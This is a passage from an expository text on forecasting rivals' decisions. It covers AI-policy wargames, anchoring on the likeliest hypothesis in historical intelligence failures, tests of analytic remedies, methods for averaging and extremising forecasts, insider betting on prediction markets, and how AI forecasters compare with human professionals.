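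Three senior facilitators drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. An earlier version of the paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), groups their observations into twelve recurring patterns. Spying was widespread, and theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or research secrets was among the most common events. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own countries. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. When one side fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, governments usually had to impose them, and deception was a problem afterwards.

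These warnings are plausible, and some concern the decisions that a forecaster of AI developers wants to predict, but no one has tested them as forecasts. Green's role-players re-enacted conflicts with known endings, so he could count how often they were right. *Intelligence Rising* is set in a future that can't yet be compared with real events, and its patterns are described with words such as "often" and "generally" instead of a probability and a date. For example, someone could cite the incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training in 2026 as evidence that companies neglect safety internally, or cite the pauses as evidence that they don't.

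The rules also shape the results. The game's designers assumed a race and decided in advance which technologies were possible. The game's stated purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risks, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as designed mainly for teaching. The finding that lagging teams often attack is evidence of how players behave under those rules. How well it predicts the behavior of real governments depends partly on how well the players portray them, and the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president.

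An organiser could turn the exercise into a forecast by picking a decision due within months, such as whether the United States will tighten its chip export rules by a given date, and briefing the teams on the current situation. The share of games that ended with tighter rules would be the estimated probability. Ten games would give only a rough estimate. If six ended with tighter rules, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 88%, before allowing for any mistakes in the briefing.

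Language models could play the parts far more cheaply than people, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that designers of recent wargames have begun to use AI. A thousand games would narrow that interval to a few percentage points, but the precision would be misleading because copies of one model share the same training and may all misjudge a leader in the same way. Using different models would help to the extent that their mistakes differ.

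Models recognizing the cases would also be a much bigger problem than it was with Green's students. A model's training data probably includes accounts of the 1975 dispute over the Euphrates, and changing the countries' names may not disguise it. A convincing test would therefore have models play states or companies whose decisions are still open, record how often the simulations end in each decision, and wait for the real outcome. A simulation in which model-run states go to war, or in which models behave like human players, can't show whether it would have predicted what a real government did.

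## Why joint judgements settle on the most likely hypothesis

A forecaster who has a base rate, some idea of what the rival wants and perhaps the results of a role-play still has to turn them into one number, often together with colleagues. The number is then a *joint judgement*, which can mean either of two things. It may combine several uncertain steps, such as what the rival is trying to achieve and what it would do in that case, or it may be an assessment that a group has agreed on. Long chains of reasoning and group discussion both encourage *anchoring on the most likely hypothesis*, which means treating the best-supported explanation as if it were certain and giving the others too little weight. (Psychologists usually mean something narrower by "anchoring", namely starting from a number and adjusting it too little.)

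### What a neglected hypothesis costs

Suppose a rival has massed troops on a border. The forecaster thinks it is 60% likely that the rival is bluffing to win concessions and 40% likely that it seriously wants the territory. A bluffing rival has a 5% chance of attacking anyway, because bluffs can get out of hand, and a serious one has a 60% chance. Then

P(attack) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.27

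A forecaster who assumes the rival is bluffing and ignores the alternative puts the chance of an attack at 5% instead of 27%. The less likely hypothesis, that the rival is serious, accounts for 24 of those 27 percentage points, so if an attack does come, there is an 89% chance that the rival was serious. A forecaster who always assumes a bluff will be right about the rival's motives in most crises of this kind, but wrong about them in almost nine out of ten that end in an attack.

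More generally, let *w* be the probability of the likeliest hypothesis, *a* the chance that the rival acts if it is true, and *b* the chance that the rival acts if it is false. The anchored forecast is *a*, and it falls short of the right one by

(1 − w)(b − a)

In this example, the error is 0.4 × 0.55, or 22 percentage points. Ignoring the less likely hypothesis does little harm when both hypotheses lead to similar behaviour. If a serious rival had only a 10% chance of attacking, the error would be two points. Ignoring the less likely hypothesis can also make a forecast too high. With the original attack probabilities, a forecaster who thought the rival 60% likely to be serious should forecast a 38% chance of attack, but ignoring the possibility of a bluff would give 60%.

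Longer chains make the problem worse. Suppose an AI developer can release its next model this quarter only if training finishes on time, the safety tests go well, the board approves, the company finds enough computing power to serve its customers, and engineers fix the last faults. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, a story in which they all happen sounds likely too, but its probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Because the release needs all five steps, 17% is also the forecast for the release. If the company could release the model another way, for example by launching in only a few countries, the forecaster would have to add the probability of that route.

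### Experiments on reasoning in stages

*The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) considers the idea that people who reason in stages treat the most likely answer at one stage as certain at the next. For example, suppose a scout sees a tank company. 80% of such companies belong to tank battalions and the rest to infantry battalions, and 70% of those tank battalions and 20% of those infantry battalions belong to armoured divisions. The chance that the company is part of an armoured division is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%. Someone who assumes the company belongs to a tank battalion would estimate 70%.

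*Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) describes an experiment in which US Army psychologists gave 18 enlisted men 24 problems of this kind. The soldiers estimated the probability that an unidentified division was of each of three types. Some problems gave information about the division itself. Others gave information only about a battalion or a company, so the soldiers had to reason through one or two extra steps. The more steps there were, the more extreme their estimates were relative to the answer from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

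This fits the best-guess idea but doesn't prove it. The soldiers' estimates varied with the strength of the evidence at each step, so the soldiers may have underweighted the intermediate uncertainty rather than ignored it.

A second experiment supports this. Johnson and Halpin gave 21 people 60 problems each, in which a source of known reliability reported some evidence and the participants stated the odds for one of two hypotheses. When the source was reliable, their odds were generally too cautious. As reliability fell, the correct odds dropped much faster than the participants' odds, until participants were generally too confident with the least reliable sources. They seem to have inferred too little from reliable reports and too much from unreliable ones. Believing every report and then reasoning correctly would not explain this pattern, because it would never have made their odds too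 cautious.

Later psychologists studied a similar habit with everyday categories. *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* gives the example of a half-covered object on a desk that might be a pen or a pencil. Someone jotting down a note can use either, but someone signing a contract needs a pen and so has to consider both possibilities. According to *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, people often base predictions on only one category, and researchers have had difficulty finding ways to correct this.

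One hopeful result in that literature is that people collected comparable evidence about both options when deciding which of two cars to buy, though not when inferring which of two kinds of car they were looking at. By analogy, analysts might look harder at a second hypothesis if asked whether to evacuate the embassy than if asked what the rival is up to, but the experiment did not test judgements about rivals.

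All this evidence comes from experiments on forecasting and inference in general, mostly using artificial problems with known probabilities, and none of them involved forecasting a real rival's decision.

### How groups lose the alternatives

A group can make the same error even if none of its members does. Suppose ten analysts assess the border crisis. Six are convinced that the rival is bluffing and put the chance of an attack at 5%, while four are convinced that it is serious and put the chance at 60%. Their average is 27%, the same as the forecast of one person who weighs both hypotheses. But if they have to agree on a text, they will probably adopt the majority's view and report that an attack is unlikely.

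Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, describes how this happens in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprints in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Some months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst circulated a draft arguing that the obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep it off the agenda. His colleagues each asked for small changes, such as correcting an overstatement or a misreading. Together the changes watered down his conclusion without anyone having to reject it outright. A senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the key judgements at the front, so only someone who read deep into the paper would have found it.

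Davis doubts that the usual explanation, "groupthink", covers most such failures. Groupthink happens in small, closed circles of like-minded people who value agreement. The failures he saw usually involved many analysts from different offices, many of whom enjoyed an argument. They failed because each defended a part of the established view. After spending hours or days agreeing on a sentence, they were also reluctant to reopen it when new evidence arrived.

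Large organisations also reason in stages, with a different team at each stage. Before the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons, senior analysts judged that Saddam Hussein's regime had weapons of mass destruction. One of the CIA's weapons specialists later acknowledged that he had accepted this best guess as "given" and had examined the evidence expecting that he could make the case for a particular weapon. The published estimate was also lopsided. Friedman and Zeckhauser count 42 paragraphs supporting the main conclusion in its opening section, followed by a two-paragraph box of doubts.

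They also examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. These are the US agencies' most closely reviewed joint assessments.

| What the estimate contained | Number of estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One possibility, with no explanation of alternatives | 200 | 53% |
| Three or more possibilities | 112 | 30% |
| A range of outcomes, but no indication of how likely each was | 70 | 18% |
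| Any probability in figures, or a phrase such as "close to even" | 16 | 4% |
| More than two outcomes, each with a probability in figures | 1 | 0.3% |

(The rows overlap, so they don't add up to 379.) These counts describe how the agencies wrote and don't directly measure how accurate they were. But a reader needs the 60% and the 40% to work out the 27%, and almost none of the estimates gave such numbers.

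*Single-outcome forecasting* means predicting one result and leaving out the rest. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a 1984 article on its hazards by Willis Armstrong and colleagues in the CIA's journal. (This is not the J. Scott Armstrong who tested role-playing.) The objections are that analysts often know too little to make a definite prediction, and that policymakers should be aware of several possible outcomes.

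The way managers judge analysts can encourage this practice. Many writers on intelligence speak of an analyst's "batting average", the share of predictions that come true. As in the example of Assad's survival, counting hits rewards a flat prediction over an honest 60/40 split, while the Brier score does the opposite. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that an analyst who cares about her batting average has little reason to study unlikely events. In the summer of 2010, few people expected uprisings across the Middle East, so she would have gained nothing by looking for signs of them.

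### Cuba, Czechoslovakia and the Yom Kippur War

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They acknowledged that nuclear missiles there would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but judged that installing them would go against Soviet practice and policy. Soviet ships had already begun to deliver the missiles, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

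Sherman Kent, who headed the office responsible for the estimate, defended it afterwards. He argued that his analysts had correctly judged what it was sensible for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to do, and that the mistake was Khrushchev's, because he misjudged how the United States would react. Khrushchev did have to withdraw the missiles within weeks, which supports Kent's view of the risks. But the analysts' task was to forecast what Khrushchev would do, and that depended on his own estimate of his chances, even if that estimate was poor. According to Davis, CIA analysts eventually learned that Khrushchev had thought refusing his generals' demands for a costly arms programme would endanger his hold on power more than ignoring American warnings about Cuba.

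The analysts could have allowed for the possibility that Khrushchev saw the risks differently without knowing whether he did. Suppose they had been 85% sure that he saw the risks as they did, and had put the chance of missiles at 2% if he did and 50% if he didn't. Their forecast would have been about 9%. That would still have looked wrong in October, but it would have been a better reason to keep searching for missiles than a statement that missiles did not fit Soviet policy.

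Kent thought at least a thousand intelligence professionals had contributed to the judgement, directly or indirectly, but involving more people did not bring in a second hypothesis. The drafters also knew that President Kennedy would welcome a finding that played down the threat, and Davis believes such knowledge often influences analysts who sincerely deny being influenced.

British analysts made a similar mistake six years later, when Alexander Dubcek's government was liberalising Communist rule in Czechoslovakia. *The Joint Intelligence Committee*, an essay by the historian Michael Goodman in Engelsberg Ideas, describes how the committee that coordinates British intelligence assessments judged the crisis. In June 1968 an exercise brought more than 25,000 Soviet and allied troops into Czechoslovakia. The last of them left on 3 August, while new exercises gathered a much larger force around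 the borders. The committee thought Moscow was putting psychological pressure on Dubcek. It judged intervention possible but unlikely, because an invasion would provoke a hostile reaction around the world and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted better relations with the West. On the night of 20 August a quarter of a million troops crossed the border.

The committee had no intelligence about Brezhnev's intentions. The Soviet leadership took its final decision on 17 August, three days before the invasion, so a spy in July could not have reported it. The committee lacked a second hypothesis, that Brezhnev might accept the world's anger if he thought he was losing control of Czechoslovakia. A later Ministry of Defence study concluded that the military evidence, taken alone, would have suggested something more than an exercise. Analysts had discounted it because they had already formed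 a view of Soviet politics.

In 1980 the British government asked Douglas Nicoll, a veteran of its intelligence service, to find out how well the Joint Intelligence Committee had foreseen acts of aggression by foreign states. Nicoll studied seven cases in detail and listed six traps, including mirror-imaging. Another, which he called "transferred judgement", was assuming that an aggressor would calculate the military balance, and so its chance of victory, as Britain would. A third was "perseveration", in which assessments made early in a crisis affect later ones even after contrary evidence appears. *The Joint Intelligence Committee and Reading the Russian Mindset* (Goodman, 2021) presents Nicoll as pessimistic about mirror-imaging, because nobody can entirely escape their own way of thinking.

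The committee discussed Nicoll's report on 4 March 1982 and said it was alert to the lessons. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April, and a government review criticised the committee for failing to warn of the invasion. Four weeks is too short to change how an organisation works, but the episode does not support the hope that reading a list of biases will protect people from them.

The Yom Kippur War of 1973 shows how perseveration works from day to day. On 6 October the CIA told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that a war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria was unlikely, hours after he had heard from other sources that it had begun. CIA analysts had seen both Arab armies mobilise, but took this for training or a precaution against an Israeli attack. They believed that shrewd authoritarian leaders don't start wars they will lose badly, and that Egypt would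 need years to rebuild the air force that Israel had destroyed in 1967. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, encouraged that belief as part of a deception. He planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles, and was convinced that he would lose power if he did not risk a war.

Ten years later the supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts explained to Davis what had gone wrong. His team had been alert to the possibility of war but decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign, which he called X. When X happened, they decided to wait for Y, and after Y they waited for Z. By the time they saw Z, the war had started.

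An invented example shows what they lost by waiting. Suppose they began by putting the chance of war at 10%, and each sign was twice as likely to appear if war was coming as if it was not. If the signs were independent evidence, the chance of war should have risen to 18% after X, 31% after Y and 47% after Z. Zlotnick writes in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an essay on probability that the CIA later declassified, that evidence seldom settles the case for one hypothesis and usually makes hypotheses more or less probable. Peace remains the most likely outcome throughout the invented example, so a team that reported only the most likely outcome could have followed the evidence perfectly and still never have issued a warning.

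Officials outside the team did become alarmed. The chairman of the committee responsible for warnings was ready to issue one two weeks in a row. Each time he called in the CIA's Middle East experts and deferred to them, because he followed the whole world and they had spent years on this one problem. His deference was reasonable, but because of it the people he was supposed to warn never heard his doubts.

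The three cases show how anchoring can happen but not how often it does, because people wrote about them only after they had gone wrong. Knowing the outcome also makes it look more foreseeable than it was. *Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011) describes experiments in which people read about the run-up to an obscure battle between the British and the Gurkhas. Some learned who had won and were then told to ignore it, but they still tended to rate that result as the one to expect.

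### Testing the remedies

The best-known remedy is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help choose between them, so the analyst gives it little weight or removes it. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if other hypotheses have more evidence for them. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on particular assumptions and lists future events that would confirm or undermine it.

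Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, were trained in the method for half a day and told to use it, while the rest could work as they liked. All of them had to judge which tribe a captured man belonged to, in an invented region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They had 12 pieces of evidence about him, such as his language, and were told how common each was in every tribe. Bayes' theorem gave a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda, the second-largest tribe, and a 31% chance that he belonged to the largest.

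| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
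| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some totals are smaller because Dhami and colleagues could not judge every answer. The training made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. It also seems to have distracted them from the base rates, which the method doesn't mention, and made their reasoning less consistent. Analysts who scored the evidence consistently were more accurate in both groups, so the inconsistency may have cancelled out some of the training's benefit.

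With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trained analysts did about three percentage points better, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 24 points worse to 29 points better. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting only contrary evidence, so the result is better evidence about training people in the method than about the method itself. The analysts were also given the four hypotheses, whereas supporters value the method largely because it makes analysts think of hypotheses they would otherwise have missed. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help on a tidy problem is unlikely to help on a messy one, which is plausible but untested.

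The puzzle also shows, though the trial did not examine this, that ranking hypotheses, even perfectly, does not give a forecaster the probability of an outcome. Two of the four tribes, the Conda and the smallest one, were hostile, so the probability that the man was hostile was 46% plus 8%, or 54%. An analyst who correctly chose the Conda and then reported that the man was hostile would have been treating a 46% guess as a fact. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a related complaint that asking analysts to disprove hypotheses invites them to discard outcomes that are unlikely but still possible.

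Their complaint extends to *devil's advocates*, colleagues whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. An advocate in the border crisis would argue that the rival was serious. The group would keep its forecast of 5% if the argument failed and move to 60% if it succeeded completely, so it wouldn't reach 27% either way. Davis is more favourable, and recommends the practice for issues where a mistake would have serious consequences. He says that it sometimes changes how analysts collect or weigh evidence, even though they usually keep their original judgement. He is drawing on experience and does not compare forecasts made with and without an advocate. An advocate whose case leads the group to put a number on the second hypothesis will have helped, whoever wins the argument.

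A simpler precaution is for everyone to write down a probability before the discussion. In 1973 the chairman of the warning committee could have recorded his own figure before the experts talked him out of his alarm. If he had put the chance of war at 40% and they had put it at 5%, a reader of both figures would have seen the disagreement and could have asked about it. Private estimates also stay separate, which matters if someone wants to average them.

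Collecting estimates privately doesn't remove an error that everybody shares. Spellman retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a group writing a school textbook. He asked the members to estimate privately how much longer it would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar projects had gone. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The group's own book took eight years. The expert had known about the earlier projects but had not used them until Kahneman asked. A forecaster should therefore ask colleagues for a base rate as well as a number. In a chain of reasoning, the forecaster should ask separately for the probability of each hypothesis and the probability that the rival acts if that hypothesis is true.

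A computer can then do the multiplication. Johnson and Halpin tested this with more than 20 intelligence officers, including those in a pilot study. The officers received 50 messages about an enemy unit near a border and had to judge whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Some related each message directly to those three actions. Others judged only what it implied about the unit's posture, and a computer worked through the remaining steps. Officers who used the computer tended to give a higher probability to what the enemy eventually did, and identified it earlier. This is the only one of these tests in which people forecast an adversary's choice, although the adversary was fictional and there was only one scenario. Johnson and Halpin also supplied the probabilities for the middle steps themselves, and warned that this might have biased the comparison.

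Even the wording of a question may help. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more accurate and more coherent probabilities when the question spelled out both possibilities. An analyst could easily ask, "What is the chance that the rival attacks, and what is the chance that it does not?"

### The case for naming the likeliest outcome

Davis spent years warning analysts about fixed ideas, but he also thought analysts could not work without them. An expert's settled view of a country is mostly accumulated knowledge of how its leaders behave. Because events usually continue in the same direction, that view usually leads to a good answer in the time available. Davis compared it to a nuclear power station, which is very productive except when it melts down.

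The British record gives this some support. According to Engelsberg Ideas, a 1951 review found that 33 of the committee's assessments of Communist intentions since 1947 had proved right, or at least not yet wrong, while three had proved wrong. In a 2021 talk, Goodman put it at about 30 right out of 33. Both give a hit rate of about 90%, though by a generous standard. A hit rate also gives every mistake the same weight, and one of the three here was the judgement that China would not enter the Korean War, made a few weeks before its army attacked the United Nations forces there.

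Engelsberg Ideas quotes a Foreign Office analyst who made the same point as a joke. Year after year, he said, worried colleagues predicted war. He denied it every time and was wrong only twice, in 1914 and 1939. If he did this for 40 years, he was right 95% of the time. Saying 0% every year would have given him a Brier score of 0.05, while a colleague who always said 5% would have scored 0.0475. The scores are almost the same, but the colleague would have given the government a reason to prepare.

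The other argument for a single answer is that readers have to act on it, and hedging can make an estimate useless. Many of the British committee's assessments were so equivocal that they would have fitted almost any outcome. Goodman partly blames the need for consensus, which can make a report vague enough for everyone to sign. In *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, Zlotnick mentions the accusation that intelligence analysts cover every contingency like an oracle, but answers that they would serve their readers badly by overstating what they know.

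Numbers avoid most of this conflict. "Probably a bluff, but with about a one in four chance of an attack" is still short, and it is harder to misread than "an attack is unlikely". Only one American estimate gave more than two outcomes with a figure for each. It covered the Soviet crisis of 1990 and set out four scenarios for the next year in a single chart, with two or three points of explanation for each. Friedman and Zeckhauser hope that this format will also reduce the pressure to dilute a text, since no one's scenario has to be left out. They accept that analysts will still disagree about the probabilities.

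The difference between 5% and 27% matters only if it changes the reader's decision. Suppose an evacuation costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of *L* units if an attack comes. The evacuation is worthwhile if the probability of an attack times *L* is greater than 1, which requires *L* to be above 3.7 at 27% and above 20 at 5%. If the loss is between those values, a government that relies on the anchored forecast will leave its staff in danger when it should have moved them. Outside that range, it would make the same decision with either number, so the most likely hypothesis is good enough. A government that evacuates at 27% should expect to have done so unnecessarily in 73 crises out of 100. Its analysts should warn it of this beforehand so that it doesn't judge the evacuation a mistake if the first month passes without an attack.

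## Combining forecasts from people, markets and AI systems

After asking colleagues for private estimates, a forecaster has to combine them into one, perhaps along with estimates from a prediction market or an AI system. The arithmetic is easy, but the best method depends on how much information the sources share, which is harder to find out.

### Three averages

Suppose four analysts forecast whether a rival state will ban exports of a chip material this year, and their probabilities are 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 29%. The median, halfway between the two middle forecasts, is 25%. A third method converts each probability *p* to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averages those and converts the result back to a probability. The log-odds are −2.94, −1.39, −0.85 and 0.41. Their mean is −1.19, which corresponds to 23%.

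The methods differ more when someone is nearly certain. In the last column of the table, the first analyst says 1% instead of 5%.

| Method | 5%, 20%, 30%, 60% | 1%, 20%, 30%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29% | 28% |
| Median | 25% | 25% |
| Mean of log-odds | 23% | 17% |

When an analyst lowers her forecast from 5% to 1%, she lengthens the odds against the event from 19:1 to 99:1, which is a much stronger claim. Averaging log-odds gives that claim its full weight, which helps if she has good evidence and hurts if she is overconfident. A single forecast of 0% would make the combined forecast zero, whatever the others thought. The median doesn't change when she moves from 5% to 1%. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions, where it limits the damage from a few careless forecasts in a large crowd. In a group of only five analysts, it makes more sense to ask her why she said 1%.

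Simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents research the same question separately. When a language model read all their forecasts and chose a final number, it did substantially worse than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when it looked for factual disagreements among the agents and searched for evidence to resolve them. This result comes from general forecasting, but a team forecasting a rival's decision could easily copy the procedure.

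### Extremising

An average can be too cautious even when every forecaster is calibrated. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters. In the first third of the period, one puts the chance of rain at 1/3 each day and the other at 2/3. In the middle third both say 1/3, and in the last third they swap their original numbers. If both are calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days in the first and last thirds and never in the middle. The mean forecast is therefore too low in the first and last thirds, at 1/2, and too high in the middle, at 1/3.

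*Extremising* tries to correct this by multiplying the log-odds of the average by a factor *a* greater than 1, which moves it away from 50%:

P = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With *a* = 1.5, the analysts' 23% becomes 14%.

Whether extremising helps depends on what the forecasters know. Suppose the chance of an export ban starts at 50%, and each of four analysts has a different, independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each says 67%, so every kind of average is also 67%. But someone who had all four pieces would double the odds four times, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Extremising with *a* = 4 gives the same answer.

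If the four had all read the same news article, they would share one piece of evidence, and 67% would be the right forecast. Extremising to 94% would then raise the expected Brier score from 0.22 to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Most groups fall between these cases. A satellite analyst, an economist and a diplomat who has negotiated with the rival probably share less information than three people who follow the same newspapers. Forecasters usually estimate *a* from past results, but few teams have enough resolved questions about rivals' decisions to do so.

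Extremising away from 50% can also go badly wrong for rare acts. Suppose the ban has a base rate of 20% and the four analysts again each have separate evidence that doubles the odds. Each says 33%, and together their evidence supports 80%. With *a* = 4, the formula turns 33% into 6%. A better version starts from the base rate. If *b* is the base rate expressed as odds and *o* is the average forecast expressed as odds, then

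combined odds = b × (o/b)ᵃ

Here the odds are 0.25 × 2⁴, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The correction also works for the two weather forecasters. It rained on 44% of days overall, so moving the forecasts away from 44% raises those of 1/2 and lowers those of 1/3.

AI forecasts may need extremising for a different reason. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example giving 60% when the evidence supports 85%, and that moving their forecasts away from 50% improved accuracy. The right correction varies by system, though. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied this type of correction to a system built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score got 1.7% worse.

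### How a market price becomes a probability

A prediction market combines forecasts through trading. A Yes share typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the event is 45% likely, she expects an average profit of 15 cents from buying it. Her purchases push the price up. Someone who thinks the price is too high can buy No shares, which pushes it down. When neither side wants to trade further, people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability.

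A prediction market's price gives more weight to people who bet more, and traders who are often wrong run out of money. The price also responds quickly to news. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 3,175 resolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The prices or crowd forecasts on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 ten days earlier (lower is better).

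A market price is a less reliable forecast when few people trade. The highest offer to buy might be 20 cents and the lowest offer to sell 40 cents, so any probability between 20% and 40% is consistent with the market. A small bet can also move the price a long way. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, argues that markets resist manipulation because others can profit by betting against a wrong price. But that requires a trader who notices the mistake and has enough money and confidence to bet against it, and an obscure question about a rival's plans may not attract one.

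Long horizons distort prices even when trading is heavy. Suppose everyone is certain that a country will not invade its neighbour within five years, but money in the bank earns 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest. A No share that pays $1 in five years is worth only 1/1.04⁵, or 82 cents, today. Nobody has a reason to pay more for it, so the Yes price can stay as high as 18 cents rather than falling to zero.

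### People who already know

Dozens of employees at a rival developer may know a model's launch date days in advance, whereas nobody knows next year's best benchmark score. These employees can tell whether the rival has already decided, which outsiders struggle to do, and anonymous markets let them make money from that knowledge.

Several clusters of bets on OpenAI's products look suspicious. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the data platform Unusual Whales flagged 60 accounts with 77 positions on launches including GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen accounts opened within 40 hours of the unveiling of OpenAI's web browser bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model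 by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

None of this proves that the traders had inside information. Launch plans leak to the press, and people looking for suspicious accounts start with the winners. To judge how unusual the winners were, one would also need to count the new accounts that bet on a launch date and lost.

VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation into the use of confidential information on prediction markets. The company's policy forbids such trading.

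Prosecutors have brought charges in two other cases, one of them against the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid. According to Mondaq's *Classified Intel, Crypto And A Special Forces Sergeant*, he made 13 trades in the days before the raid and profited by about $409,881. He had first tried and failed to open an account at a regulated American exchange. The other case, from May 2026, is against a Google engineer accused of betting on the company's unpublished list of the year's top searches. National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* puts his stake at about $2.7 million and his profit at about $1.2 million. The list is a marketing product rather than a strategic decision, but an employee could bet on a release date in the same way.

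BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* also describes nine linked accounts that placed 80 bets on American military action in Iran, got 98% of them right and won $2.4 million. That record is hard to explain by luck, but the analytics firm that found the accounts did not establish who owned them.

Gizmodo reports that the platforms at first indicated they would accept informed bets, but they have since become less welcoming. By May 2026, Polymarket was pointing to its cooperation with prosecutors and telling OPB that "bad actors leave footprints" (*DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026). Its rival Kalshi opened more insider-trading investigations in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. In October, it was examining small bets that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary (ABC 10 News San Diego,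 *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*, 2026).

American law allows some bets by people who know more than the public. National Law Review's *Insider Predicting?* explains that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these contracts, relies on a rule against fraud. The rule covers people who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to someone else, such as an employer. It is still unclear whether a company's confidentiality policy is enough to create that duty, and how much authority the regulator has over foreign markets.

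Supporters of informed trading argue that it makes the market price more accurate, which gives everyone who sees it a better forecast. If an employee who knows the launch date buys Yes shares until they cost 90 cents, outsiders learn something they could not have learned otherwise.

But an insider makes more money by buying without moving the price. A&O Shearman's *Prediction Markets And Insider Trading* (2026) reports that the soldier allegedly bought more than 436,000 Yes shares in a contract on whether Maduro would be out by the end of January. The shares would have paid out about $436,000, so his reported profit implies that he bought them for about 6 or 7 cents each. At that price, Maduro's removal still looked very unlikely, even though someone who knew about the raid was buying. If his bets had moved the price to 60 cents, they might have warned Maduro. Insiders also tend to bet late,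 which leaves outsiders little time to act, and other traders may leave a market where they expect to lose to insiders. Neither side has a study that measures the net effect of insider trading on accuracy for decisions of this kind.

A forecaster can treat a burst of bets from new accounts as evidence of a coming release without trusting it completely. Suppose the chance of a release this week was 30% before the burst, and such bursts occur before half of all releases but also in 10% of weeks without one. The chance rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.07), or 68%. It should rise less if the rival might have placed the bets to mislead people, which would cost very little in a thin market.

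### How good AI forecasters have become

AI systems have recently come to roughly match skilled human forecasters on public tests of questions that resolve within months. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best AI systems scored −20.0 against ten professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. In the spring 2026 tournament, the AI team scored −1.25 on 99 questions, which were too few to show that either side was better (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37).

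Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. Combining forecasts from several AI systems helped: the best system alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten systems scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker systems.

Shared errors also limit what a larger team can achieve. If the forecasts' errors all have the same variance and the correlation between any two is ρ, then averaging *n* forecasts leaves this share of the variance:

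ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasts removes 18% of the error variance, and averaging more can remove at most 20%. If the correlation is 0.2, averaging ten removes 72%. Many AI forecasters use the same few language models and news services, so their errors are probably highly correlated. The developer of the best open-source system in the spring tournament included xAI's Grok model because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models' forecasts.

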